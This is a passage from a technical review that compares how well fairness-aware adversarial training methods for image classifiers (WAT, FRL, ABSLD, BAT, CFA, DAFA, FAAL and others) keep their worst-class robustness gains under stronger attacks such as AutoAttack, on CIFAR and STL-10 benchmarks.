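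| Method | Average, ResNet-18 | Worst class, ResNet-18 | Average, WideResNet-34-10 | Worst class, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 3.05 | 3.5 | 2.46 | 2.4 |
| FRL, reweighting | 2.94 | 5.4 | 2.23 | 2.9 |
| FRL, reweighting and remargining | 3.22 | 5.9 | 2.27 | 4.3 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 2.98 | 4.6 | 2.60 | 2.8 |
| WAT | 3.09 | 6.5 | 2.41 | 4.2 |

On ResNet-18, average accuracy falls by about three points from PGD-100 to the stronger attack for every method, including the baseline. Worst-class accuracy falls by 3.5 points for TRADES, the baseline, and by 4.6 to 6.5 points for the fairness-aware methods. PGD-100 therefore overstates the worst-class robustness of the fairness-aware methods more than that of TRADES, which the averages don't show. The difference is smaller on the larger network, where two of the four defenses fall by only about half a point more than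 the baseline.

These drops are small compared with those seen when a defense masks its gradients. The masked model in Croce and Hein's tests lost almost 40 points between an improved PGD and their full set of attacks. Nothing in Li and Liu's results suggests that WAT or FRL masks its gradients. The defenses may instead move many images of the weak class just far enough from the decision boundary that PGD-100 fails on them but a better attack succeeds.

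Part of the difference is a matter of scale, because a model that classifies more worst-class images correctly under PGD-100 has more to lose under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack caused TRADES to misclassify 14% of the worst-class images it had classified correctly under PGD-100. If WAT had lost the same 14%, its worst-class accuracy would have fallen from 36.6% to 31.5%, and its gain over TRADES would have shrunk to 9.8 points. Its accuracy actually fell to 30.1%, a loss of 18%. Scale therefore explains somewhat more than half of the three-point drop in WAT's gain, and the rest comes from WAT losing a larger proportion of its images than TRADES. Both versions of FRL also lose about 18% on ResNet-18, but cost-sensitive learning loses 14%, like TRADES. On the larger network, only WAT and FRL with both techniques lose a larger proportion than TRADES.

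There is a further complication, because the worst class may be a different class under each attack. Suppose class j is the weakest under PGD and class i is the weakest under AutoAttack. With $a_k^P$ and $a_k^A$ for the accuracy of class k under the two attacks, the drop in worst-class accuracy then lies between the drops of those two classes:

$$a_j^P-a_j^A \;\le\; \min_k a_k^P-\min_k a_k^A \;\le\; a_i^P-a_i^A$$

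As an invented example, suppose a stronger attack lowers accuracy on cats from 36% to 32% and on deer from 37% to 30%. The reported worst-class accuracy drops six points, from 36% (cats) to 30% (deer), which matches neither the four-point drop for cats nor the seven-point drop for deer.

A stronger attack is more likely to change which class is worst in a fairness-aware model, because such a model brings its weak classes closer together. A class far below the others, as cats usually are under TRADES, stays the worst whatever the attack. But if three classes are within two points of each other, whichever one the stronger attack hurts most becomes the worst. Worst-class accuracy then tends to drop more than a typical class's accuracy, even if the defense has no particular flaw, which may explain some of the excess in the table.

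Li and Liu give some evidence that the switch is not the main cause. Their appendix compares class accuracies under PGD-100 and AutoAttack, and they describe class 4, which is the cat in the dataset's usual order, as the most vulnerable under both, as it is under CW. They write this when comparing WAT with FRL, so it probably holds for the FRL models, which show large drops. They plot the class accuracies instead of listing them, so a change in the weakest class can't be ruled out for WAT and cost-sensitive learning.

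The appendix also gives the variance in accuracy between classes under both attacks, which doesn't depend on which class is the worst. Converted to standard deviations, the spread on ResNet-18 grows under the stronger attack from 15.8 to 16.7 points for TRADES, from 12.2 to 13.5 for FRL with both techniques, and from 11.4 to 12.4 for WAT. The increase is slightly larger for the two defended models, but WAT remains clearly more even than TRADES under either attack.

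### ABSLD and its two baselines

Zhao and colleagues tested ABSLD, their method of sharpening the labels of hard classes, on two networks and three datasets. They used PGD-20, a 30-step CW attack, AutoAttack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks, takes a single step of the full budget.

ABSLD controls the sharpness of a label through a temperature τ. The teacher network divides its logits by τ before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature gives a sharp label and a high one a smooth label. After each epoch, ABSLD adjusts the temperature of every class k:

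$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k-\eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

$R_k$ is the smaller "student" network's loss on attacked images of class k, and $\bar R$ is the mean of $R_k$ over all classes. When $\eta_\tau$ is at its starting value of 0.1, the temperature of the class whose loss is furthest from the mean changes by 0.1, and the other temperatures change in proportion to their classes' distance from the mean. Temperatures start at 1 and usually stay between 0.5 and 5. Clean images have a separate set of temperatures, adjusted in the same way.

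Zhao and colleagues built ABSLD by adding class-specific temperatures to RSLAD, which trains a student network on a robust teacher's soft labels but treats all classes alike. Comparing ABSLD with TRADES therefore measures the combined effect of the teacher and the temperatures, while comparing it with RSLAD comes closer to isolating the effect of the temperatures. The table gives ABSLD's gain over each baseline in percentage points, for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and the weakest tenth of classes on CIFAR-100. MobileNet-v2 is a compact network designed for phones.

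| Dataset and network | Baseline | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | TRADES | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | RSLAD | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 49% |
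| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | TRADES | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | RSLAD | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 67% |

On CIFAR-10, ABSLD keeps a gain of more than five points under AutoAttack in every comparison. On CIFAR-100, its gain is smaller to begin with, and between half and two thirds of it remains under AutoAttack. Again, the gain shrinks mostly because both models lose similar proportions of their accuracy. On ResNet-18, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack reduced the number of correctly classified images in the weakest tenth of classes by 43% for TRADES and 47% for ABSLD. Under AutoAttack, ABSLD still classified 1.75 times as many of these images correctly as TRADES.

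The average accuracies are less favorable to ABSLD. In the WAT experiments the stronger attack lowered every model's average by about the same amount. Here it costs ABSLD more than the baselines. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ABSLD's average falls by 4.25 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, and RSLAD's by 2.75. On CIFAR-100 the drops are 7.05 and 4.73 points. This changes what the method appears to cost:

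| ABSLD's average accuracy minus RSLAD's (ResNet-18) | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.25 | −1.07 |

Under PGD-20, ABSLD improves accuracy on the weak classes and on average. Its average is the highest of all the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared with this network, on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, its average accuracy falls to fourth on CIFAR-10 and fifth on CIFAR-100, and its worst-class gain comes with a loss of about one point in the average. That loss is modest next to the 5.5-point worst-class gain on CIFAR-10, but it does not appear under PGD-20.

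Zhao and colleagues also trained a variant whose worst-class gain under CW became a loss under AutoAttack. To test whether temperatures need to adapt during training, they fixed them by hand at 0.5 for the difficult classes and 5 for the easy ones. This model's worst class scored 29.8% under CW, 2.7 points better than TRADES, but 24.4% under AutoAttack, 1.5 points worse. The adaptive model's worst class scored 32.8% under CW and 31.0% under AutoAttack.

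Without a teacher, applying the class temperatures to soft labels from ordinary label smoothing raised worst-class accuracy from 20.6% to 27.1% under CW and from 18.0% to 25.7% under AutoAttack. The gain was larger under the stronger attack, at 7.7 points compared with 6.5. But TRADES scored 27.1% and 25.9% in the same two tests, so without the teacher the method only roughly matched the standard baseline.

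The paper's best worst-class result comes from combining ABSLD with reweighting and remargining. This model scored 36.3% on its worst class under CW and 35.0% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score is 9.1 points above that of TRADES, and the model's average is also higher, at 49.17% against 48.17%. Zhao and colleagues report no PGD result for the combination, so it is unknown how much of its gain under a weak attack remains under a strong one, but its worst-class score falls only 1.3 points from CW to AutoAttack.

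A gain can also grow under a stronger attack on a harder dataset. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 50 test images each, so the weakest tenth of classes covers 1,000 images. RSLAD's accuracy on its weakest tenth fell from 4.1% under PGD-20 to 0.9% under AutoAttack, while ABSLD's fell from 4.6% to 2.3%, so ABSLD's lead grew from 0.5 points to 1.4. The share kept is 280%, but the gain rose only from five images to 14.

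### Fair-ARD

Fair-ARD is a reweighting method that also trains a student network with a teacher's help. It counts how many PGD steps an attacker needs to fool the network on images of each class, and gives more weight to classes that take fewer steps. The results here are from Zhao and colleagues, who compared Fair-ARD with their own method.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy was 0.5 points below that of TRADES under PGD-20, 1.2 points above it under CW and 0.8 points below it under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues also tried three other versions of Fair-ARD, built on different distillation methods. Under AutoAttack, the four versions had worst-class accuracies between 22.3% and 25.4%, below the 25.9% of TRADES. The version built on RSLAD scored 25.4%, just below plain RSLAD's 25.5%.

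On MobileNet-v2, Fair-ARD does much better, with worst-class accuracy 5.5 points above TRADES under AutoAttack. Its gain under PGD, a weaker attack, is unclear because the PGD results for this model look like a copying error. The average of 50.91% and the worst class of 29.90% are identical to the ResNet-18 figures, although the normalized standard deviations differ. The listed worst-class accuracy is also lower under PGD than under CW (30.8%), whereas the other trained defenses in that table do worse under CW.

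On CIFAR-100, the gains over TRADES in the weakest tenth of classes are small. With ResNet-18 they fall from 1.4 points under PGD-20 to 0.7 under AutoAttack, and with MobileNet-v2 they fall from 1.1 to 0.8.

### TRIX and FAIR-TAT

Two methods from one research group change the kind of attack used in training. An untargeted attack pushes an image towards any wrong class, while a targeted attack pushes it towards a particular one. Targeted attacks are usually weaker because the target class may be far from the image.

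*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) trains strong classes on targeted attacks with a randomly chosen target and weak classes on untargeted ones. It computes a weight for each class from how often the network confuses that class with others on clean images. Classes with an above-average weight are treated as weak, and they also get a larger perturbation budget and more influence on the loss.

Their main table lists results for ResNet-18 on three datasets under the heading of AutoAttack, although the text names the adaptive version, A3. A separate table gives PGD results for CIFAR-10. The two together suggest that TRIX keeps most of its gain:

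| Method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Worst class, PGD | Worst class, A3 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 26.80% | 23.11% | – |
| DAFA | 36.50% (+9.7) | 30.20% (+7.1) | 73% |
| TRIX | 38.90% (+12.1) | 32.65% (+9.5) | 79% |

The drops follow the same pattern as in the WAT experiments. Average accuracy falls by 4.7 points for TRADES and 4.1 for TRIX, while worst-class accuracy falls by 3.7 points for TRADES and about 6.3 for TRIX. TRIX leads DAFA by 2.4 points under both attacks.

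The PGD and A3 results may come from different training runs, however. The A3 figures are averages over five runs and the last five epochs of each, and the clean accuracies in the two tables don't match (82.17% and 82.41% for TRADES). A few tenths of a point of these drops could therefore have nothing to do with the attack. For CIFAR-100 and the third dataset, STL-10, the main results cover only A3. TRIX raises worst-class accuracy from 1.49% to 2.89% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.61% to 10.97% on STL-10. These figures show a gain under a strong attack, but without weak-attack results we can't tell how much a weak attack would have exaggerated it.

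The group's earlier method, *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024), uses targeted attacks for all classes and picks each class as a target in proportion to how often the network wrongly assigns images to it. If a third of all mistakes are images wrongly labeled "cat", about a third of the training attacks on other classes aim at "cat". FAIR-TAT also gives weak classes a smaller training budget than strong ones, the opposite of what most remargining methods do.

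Medi and colleagues used PGD for their main comparison and added tests with AutoAttack and Square Attack. On CIFAR-10 they combined FAIR-TAT with nine versions of adversarial training, and worst-class accuracy under PGD rose in all nine, by 0.1 to 4.0 points. With TRADES it rose from 24.3% to 26.2%, while the average fell from 53.1% to 51.9%. A gain this small could disappear under a stronger attack. WAT's gain shrank by three points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack, more than the 1.9 points FAIR-TAT added to TRADES.

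On CIFAR-100, adding FAIR-TAT to TRADES raised worst-class accuracy from 2.0% to 8.9% under PGD in the FAIR-TAT paper. In the later TRIX paper, the same combination scored 1.74% under A3, against 1.49% for TRADES alone. The smaller gain can't be attributed to the stronger attack alone, because the two papers trained different models, and the CIFAR-10 results show that the training made a difference. On that dataset, the worst-class accuracy of FAIR-TAT with TRADES was 28.13% under A3 in the TRIX paper and 26.2% under PGD in the FAIR-TAT paper. The same model would be unlikely to score higher under the stronger attack.

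Other recent papers report results under strong attacks inconsistently. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports average and worst-class accuracy under PGD-20, CW-20 and AutoAttack in one comparison, but omits AutoAttack from another, which includes TRADES as a baseline. The main comparisons for ABSLD and TRIX both leave out FairAT, another fairness-aware defense, so neither shows how well FairAT's gain would hold up under the same evaluation.

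## Earlier defenses re-run by other authors under strong attacks

Later papers retrain earlier defenses as baselines and often test them under stronger attacks than the original papers used. In these tests on CIFAR-10, FRL (2021) and CFA (2023) kept their worst-class gains, although the size of the gains varies between studies. BAT (2023) did worse than plain TRADES on the worst class.

### What FRL, BAT and CFA claimed

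Han Xu and colleagues introduced FRL in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. FRL further trains an already robust network and limits how much robustness may differ between classes. The limit, τ, is typically 0.05 or 0.07. When a class breaks it, training applies reweighting, remargining or both to that class. Xu and colleagues claimed that FRL reduced the errors of the weakest classes.

Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, followed FRL's evaluation and tested with PGD-20 on the cross-entropy loss. Their method, BAT, addresses two imbalances. PGD needs more steps to fool the network on some classes than on others, and the network tends to assign the altered images to a few classes. For the first, BAT stops the training attack as soon as the network makes a mistake, then trains on the last version of the image that the network classified correctly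 and the first that it got wrong. For the second, an extra loss term pulls the network's predictions on both versions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

Sun and colleagues published error rates. Subtracting these from 100% gives the following accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD-20, average | PGD-20, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
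| Standard adversarial training | 86.57% | 68.6% | 47.10% | 18.8% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 84.21% | 63.7% | 52.61% | 26.2% |
| FRL, τ = 0.05 | 85.21% | 73.1% | 46.45% | 19.4% |
| FRL, τ = 0.07 | 84.90% | 72.5% | 48.74% | 23.8% |
| BAT | 87.09% | 74.1% | 55.52% | 29.7% |

BAT has the highest accuracy in every column, including clean accuracy, which is unusual because robust networks normally give up some of it. The abstract claims a worst-class improvement of 5 to 10%. That roughly fits the comparisons with standard adversarial training and FRL, but the gain over TRADES is only 3.5 points. Worst-class accuracy rose from 3% with TRADES to 6% with BAT on CIFAR-100, and from 18.1% to 19.9% on ImageNette. Sun and colleagues put their AutoAttack results in a supplement.

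Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, used AutoAttack from the start and averaged five training runs. CFA gives weak classes a smaller training budget, whereas FRL gives them a larger one. After every epoch it sets the budget of class k to

$$\epsilon_k=(\lambda_1+t_k)\,\epsilon$$

where $t_k$ is the share of attacked training images of class k that the network classified correctly, and $\lambda_1$ is 0.3 when CFA builds on TRADES. A class at 40% then trains with a budget of 5.6/255, and a class at 90% with 9.6/255. Wei and colleagues chose this direction after training networks with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. At the networks' peak, the robustness of hard classes dropped once the budget passed 8/255, while easy classes kept improving. A similar rule adjusts β, the weight of the robustness term in TRADES, for each class.

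CFA also averages the network's weights across training epochs, but unlike ordinary weight averaging, it skips any epoch in which the worst class scores below 20% on a small set of held-out images.

The table shows AutoAttack results for a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy.

| Method | Average, best checkpoint | Worst class, best checkpoint | Average, last checkpoint | Worst class, last checkpoint |
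|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.3% | 21.7% | 46.9% | 18.5% |
| TRADES with ordinary averaging | 49.7% | 24.2% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% | 49.3% | 21.5% |
| FRL | 45.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 23.1% |

CFA gains 4.8 points over TRADES at the best checkpoint, but ordinary weight averaging alone provides 2.5 of them. Wei and colleagues' case against FRL rests mainly on average accuracy, where CFA leads by more than four points. On the worst class, CFA leads FRL by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and trails it by 1.6 at the last one.

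### How DAFA sets its weights

The broadest re-run of earlier defenses comes from the 2024 paper on DAFA, in which Lee and colleagues compared their method with FRL, CFA, BAT and WAT. DAFA moves weight between pairs of classes. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network assigns to class j when it sees attacked images of class i. If class i is harder than class j, meaning that $p_i(i)<p_j(j)$, then DAFA changes the two weights as follows:

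$$W_i \leftarrow W_i+\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j),\qquad W_j \leftarrow W_j-\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

All weights start at 1, and λ controls the size of the changes. Each transfer lowers one class's weight and raises another's by the same amount, so the total stays the same.

In an invented example, the network gives cats a probability of 0.4 of being cats, 0.2 of being dogs and 0.02 of being trucks. It recognizes dogs with probability 0.5 and trucks with probability 0.8. With λ at 1, a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 moves from dogs to cats, and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 moves from trucks to cats. Dogs lose about six times as much weight as trucks, even though trucks are the easier class, because the network confuses cats with dogs far more often.

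Each class's final weight multiplies both its cross-entropy loss and its training budget, so a weight of 1.116 for the cat class would give it a budget of 8.9/255. Lee and colleagues calculate the weights once, after 70 of the 110 training epochs, from predictions that training already produces.

### FRL, CFA and BAT in DAFA's tests on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues ran the original code for each competing defense and attacked the resulting models with A3. They trained with three random seeds and, for most methods, averaged the results of five late checkpoints per seed, or 15 models in total. For FRL they reported the result with the highest worst-class accuracy. In the main comparison they used each competing defense's own training schedule, which was 200 epochs for CFA and BAT, 100 for WAT, and 40 epochs of fine-tuning an existing network for FRL. They trained TRADES and DAFA for 110 epochs.

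| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| FRL | 44.68% | 25.84% |
| CFA | 50.78% | 27.62% |
| BAT | 45.89% | 17.82% |
| WAT | 46.30% | 28.55% |
| DAFA | 49.05% | 30.53% |

FRL, CFA and WAT all improved worst-class accuracy over TRADES, by 4.5 to 7.2 points. CFA also raised average accuracy, while FRL and WAT lowered it by 5.1 and 3.5 points. BAT had lower worst-class and average accuracy than TRADES.

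The training schedule affects worst-class accuracy, so using a single TRADES baseline is unfair to methods trained on other schedules. In an appendix to the DAFA paper, Lee and colleagues therefore trained a new TRADES baseline on each competing method's schedule, and they also trained every method on DAFA's schedule. The gains below are calculated from their worst-class accuracies.

| Method | Rival's own schedule | Gain over TRADES on that schedule | DAFA's schedule | Gain over TRADES on that schedule |
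|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 25.84% | +5.3 | 26.47% | +5.2 |
| CFA | 27.62% | +7.2 | 27.04% | +5.7 |
| BAT | 17.82% | −3.1 | 17.59% | −3.7 |
| WAT | 28.55% | +7.0 | 28.84% | +7.5 |

BAT's reversal therefore does not depend on the schedule, and the other three gains persist in both settings. Lee and colleagues also ran DAFA on the schedules of FRL, CFA and BAT, where it scored between 29.14% and 29.68% and beat each method on that method's own schedule.

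The DAFA study's re-run of CFA gave slightly higher worst-class accuracy than the 26.5% Wei and colleagues had reported. Without weight averaging, CFA's class-specific budgets and regularization raised the worst-class accuracy of TRADES from 20.42% to 22.58%. Adding ordinary averaging raised it to 23.16%, while using CFA's selective averaging instead raised it to 27.62%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from selective averaging, which discards the epochs in which the weakest class did badly.

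### Why BAT looked robust under PGD

BAT's reversal may have happened because Lee and colleagues trained it badly, or because PGD-20 overstated its robustness in the original tests.

Sun and colleagues' BAT model had a clean accuracy of 87.09% on average and 74.1% on its worst class, and the re-run had 87.16% and 74.02%. This close agreement suggests that Lee and colleagues trained essentially the same kind of network. Under attack, however, the two sets of results differ widely. BAT's average falls from 55.52% under PGD-20 to 45.89% under A3, and its worst class falls from 29.7% to 17.82%. For TRADES on BAT's schedule, the average falls from 52.61% to 49.53% and the worst class from 26.2% to 20.93%. The stronger attack lowers worst-class accuracy by about 12 points for BAT and about five for TRADES. These figures combine training runs from two laboratories, so the exact drops are uncertain,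 but the gap is much larger than the usual difference between runs.

In Sun and colleagues' ablation, which removed parts of BAT one at a time, the whole worst-class gain over TRADES depended on the loss term that pulls predictions towards equal probabilities. Without that term, BAT's worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 was 26.1%, practically the same as TRADES at 26.2%. With it, the accuracy was 29.7%.

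Flat predictions could weaken a cross-entropy attack in particular. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i}=p_i \quad (i\neq y),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class i. The attacker pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. When one wrong class stands out, the attack concentrates on it. When the probabilities are nearly equal, the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once and may reach none of them. A margin loss always aims at a single rival class, and AutoAttack's targeted attack tries the wrong classes one by one. This mechanism fits the results, but it remains a conjecture, since the DAFA study compares final accuracies and does not examine BAT's gradients.

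In a separate training run, Zhao and colleagues also found that BAT had lower worst-class accuracy than TRADES under AutoAttack. The two methods were level on average in their results, but in the DAFA study BAT's average was 3.6 points lower when both methods used BAT's schedule.

### CIFAR-100 and STL-10

The gains that held on CIFAR-10 mostly disappear on the two harder datasets. The table compares each method's worst-class accuracy under A3 with that of TRADES trained on the same schedule. The figures again come from Lee and colleagues.

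| Method | CIFAR-100, TRADES | CIFAR-100, defended | STL-10, TRADES | STL-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 2.00% | 1.80% | 6.95% | 7.94% |
| CFA | 1.07% | 1.67% | 5.51% | 7.69% |
| BAT | 1.00% | 0.20% | 5.95% | 3.22% |
| WAT | 1.50% | 1.87% | 5.13% | 6.72% |
| DAFA | 1.33% | 2.33% | 7.73% | 10.73% |

On CIFAR-100, one percentage point of worst-class accuracy is one test image. DAFA gained exactly one image on average, and no rival gained that much. CFA's 0.6-point gain does not come from its class-specific settings, because TRADES with ordinary weight averaging reached 1.73%, slightly above CFA, with a much higher average robust accuracy (26.80% against 23.49%). On DAFA's schedule, FRL tied with TRADES at 1.33%, CFA fell to 1.07% and BAT to 0.13%, and only WAT improved, to 1.93%.

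On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues reported a worst-class accuracy of 6% for BAT under PGD-20, twice that of TRADES. Under A3, BAT's worst-class accuracy was usually zero.

STL-10 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, but its 800 test images per class make small differences more informative. FRL, CFA and WAT each improved weakest-class accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over TRADES on their own schedule. But the TRADES baselines range from 5.13% to 7.73% depending on the schedule, and the best uses DAFA's. Switching TRADES to that schedule raised weakest-class accuracy by up to 2.6 points, more than any of the three defenses did.

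In the DAFA paper's main table, FRL gains 0.2 points of worst-class accuracy over the 7.73% baseline, CFA loses a few hundredths of a point and WAT loses 1.0. The results are similar when all methods use DAFA's schedule. FRL scores 8.48%, CFA 7.93% and WAT 7.89%, so only FRL gains more than 0.2 points, and it loses three points of average accuracy. DAFA's three-point gain on STL-10 amounts to 24 images, and its average accuracy falls by 1.4 points.

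### FAAL's tests of FRL, CFA and WAT

A team unrelated to the designers of TRADES, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, proposed a method called FAAL and compared it with three earlier defenses. FAAL inserts a third step into adversarial training, between the attack and the update of the network. This step searches for the class weights q that make the total loss as large as possible:

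$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\mathrm{KL}(U,q)\le\tau}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$P_c$ is the distribution of images of class c, and U is the uniform distribution, which weights all classes equally. The constraint keeps q within a distance τ of U. When τ is zero, FAAL is ordinary adversarial training. When τ is 0.5, the value used for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes could receive up to about 57% of the total weight.

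FAAL computes new weights for every batch of images, while WAT and FRL adjust theirs once per epoch from results on held-out images. FAAL bases the weights on each class's CW margin, computed from probabilities instead of logits. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than cross-entropy. The extra step adds little training time, with an epoch on CIFAR-10 taking 2.69 minutes compared with 2.63 for TRADES.

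FAAL can fine-tune an already trained robust network in two epochs, and Zhang and colleagues tested it this way against FRL. They ran FRL's public code for 80 epochs and reported its best results. Both methods started from four WideResNet-34-10 networks, trained with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which trains differently on images that the network already misclassifies) and TRADES-AWP (which also perturbs the network's weights during training). The table shows FRL with τ at 0.05 and the basic version of FAAL, with gains over the starting network in brackets.

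| Starting network | Fine-tuning | Worst class, PGD-20 | Worst class, AutoAttack | Share of the gain kept | Average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 29.9% | 24.4% | – | 52.46% |
| Standard | FRL | 38.1% (+8.2) | 33.1% (+8.7) | 106% | 46.97% |
| Standard | FAAL | 37.6% (+7.7) | 35.7% (+11.3) | 147% | 50.81% |
| TRADES | none | 27.1% | 23.2% | – | 52.51% |
| TRADES | FRL | 40.6% (+13.5) | 35.4% (+12.2) | 90% | 49.97% |
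| TRADES | FAAL | 39.8% (+12.7) | 35.3% (+12.1) | 95% | 50.91% |
| MART | none | 32.5% | 22.0% | – | 50.95% |
| MART | FRL | 37.5% (+5.0) | 31.7% (+9.7) | 194% | 49.19% |
| MART | FAAL | 37.8% (+5.3) | 34.0% (+12.0) | 226% | 48.63% |
| TRADES-AWP | none | 28.8% | 25.8% | – | 56.18% |
| TRADES-AWP | FRL | 31.7% (+2.9) | 27.7% (+1.9) | 66% | 46.50% |
| TRADES-AWP | FAAL | 35.0% (+6.2) | 30.6% (+4.8) | 77% | 49.87% |

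FRL still improves worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack for all four starting networks. The gain is larger than under PGD-20 for the networks trained with standard adversarial training and MART, because they lose more worst-class accuracy under the stronger attack than their fine-tuned versions do. The loss is largest for the MART network, whose worst-class accuracy falls from 32.5% under PGD-20 to 22.0% under AutoAttack. PGD-20 therefore overstated this baseline's robustness and made the gains from FRL and FAAL appear half as large as they are under AutoAttack.

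With TRADES-AWP, FRL raises worst-class accuracy by 1.9 points but lowers average accuracy by 9.7 points. FAAL does better there. A stronger version of FAAL that also perturbs the weights raises worst-class accuracy to 37.0%, with an average of 53.93%. With TRADES as the starting network, FRL and FAAL are one image apart on the worst class under AutoAttack. They differ mainly in training time, which is two epochs for FAAL and 80 for FRL.

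On the smaller PreActResNet-18, FRL raised a TRADES network's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.7% to 28.3%, according to the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*. This 7.6-point gain is 75% of the 10.1-point gain FRL made under PGD-20. FAAL reached 28.8% under AutoAttack, which is five more correctly classified images than FRL.

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks from scratch. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy was 20.7% with TRADES, 26.5% with CFA, 30.7% with WAT and 33.6% with FAAL built on TRADES. FAAL's average accuracy was 48.48%, close to the 49.05% of TRADES. Part of FAAL's 12.9-point worst-class gain over TRADES probably comes from weight averaging, which it uses from epoch 100. Ordinary weight averaging alone added 2.5 points to TRADES in Wei and colleagues' tests and 1.7 in Lee and colleagues'.

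The CFA figures in this comparison may not be an independent test. Zhang and colleagues combine CFA with two kinds of adversarial training and report average and worst-class accuracy for each, on clean images and under AutoAttack. All eight numbers match those in Wei and colleagues' paper after rounding, although the two papers' TRADES baselines differ. Retraining CFA would be unlikely to reproduce all eight so exactly, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested a released model or copied the published results.

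In another test in the supplement, Zhang and colleagues adapted CFA and WAT to two epochs of fine-tuning on a network whose worst class scored 24.4% under AutoAttack. CFA raised this to 24.7%, WAT to 25.2% and FAAL to 35.7%. Neither CFA nor WAT was meant for such short training. At WAT's usual setting, a class whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's would have only about 5% more weight in the second epoch. The test shows that FAAL works faster, but it is weak evidence about how WAT or CFA perform after full training.

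Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are too coarse to rank the methods. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy was 1% with TRADES, 2% with FRL and CFA, and 3% with WAT and FAAL.

### When the weakest class in training is not the weakest in testing

Reweighting methods depend on correctly identifying the classes that need help, but *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* questions whether results on the training images are a good guide. The paper finds that the class with the lowest AutoAttack accuracy can differ between training and test images for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL made the class accuracies on the two sets agree less than they did after ordinary adversarial training.

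The paper's alternative sets no class weights. It uses a confusion matrix C, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of class-j images that the network assigns to class i under attack. The diagonal is zero, so each column adds up to the error rate of one class, and the largest column sum, written $\|C\|_1$, is the worst-class error. The paper proves a bound of the following form:

$$\|C_{\text{true}}\|_1\;\le\;\nu\,\|C_{\text{train}}\|_2+R$$

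$C_{\text{true}}$ describes errors on new images from the same source, and $C_{\text{train}}$ describes errors on the training images. The spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector. R depends on the network and the size of the training set, and ν depends on the number of classes. The method adds the spectral norm to the training loss, so training reduces confusion across all classes instead of targeting one.

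The bound is too loose to guarantee much and serves mainly as motivation. For a ten-by-ten matrix, the largest column sum can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times the spectral norm, so a training norm of 0.3 would limit the worst-class error only to 95%, even before adding R. The proof is for fully connected networks and a limit on the overall size of the change to an image, whereas the usual tests limit the change to each pixel.

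The finding about training and test classes suggests a limit to what reweighting can achieve, but it does not invalidate the gains other teams measured for FRL and FAAL, because they used test images.

### How far to trust a rival's re-run

Each of these re-runs comes from a team promoting a competing method. The teams also overlap, since Ronghui Mu co-wrote both the FAAL paper and the one on confusion matrices. RobustBench does not show whether the worst-class gains hold, because it ranks models by average accuracy.

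The table lists worst-class results on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks, for ResNet-18 or its PreAct variant. The first entry for each of WAT, DAFA and CFA is the designers' own result. The TRADES baseline comes from the same study.

| Defense | Tested by | Attack | Worst class | TRADES | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAT | Li and Liu | AutoAttack | 30.1% | 21.7% | +8.4 |
| WAT | Lee and colleagues | A3 | 28.55% | 21.31% | +7.2 |
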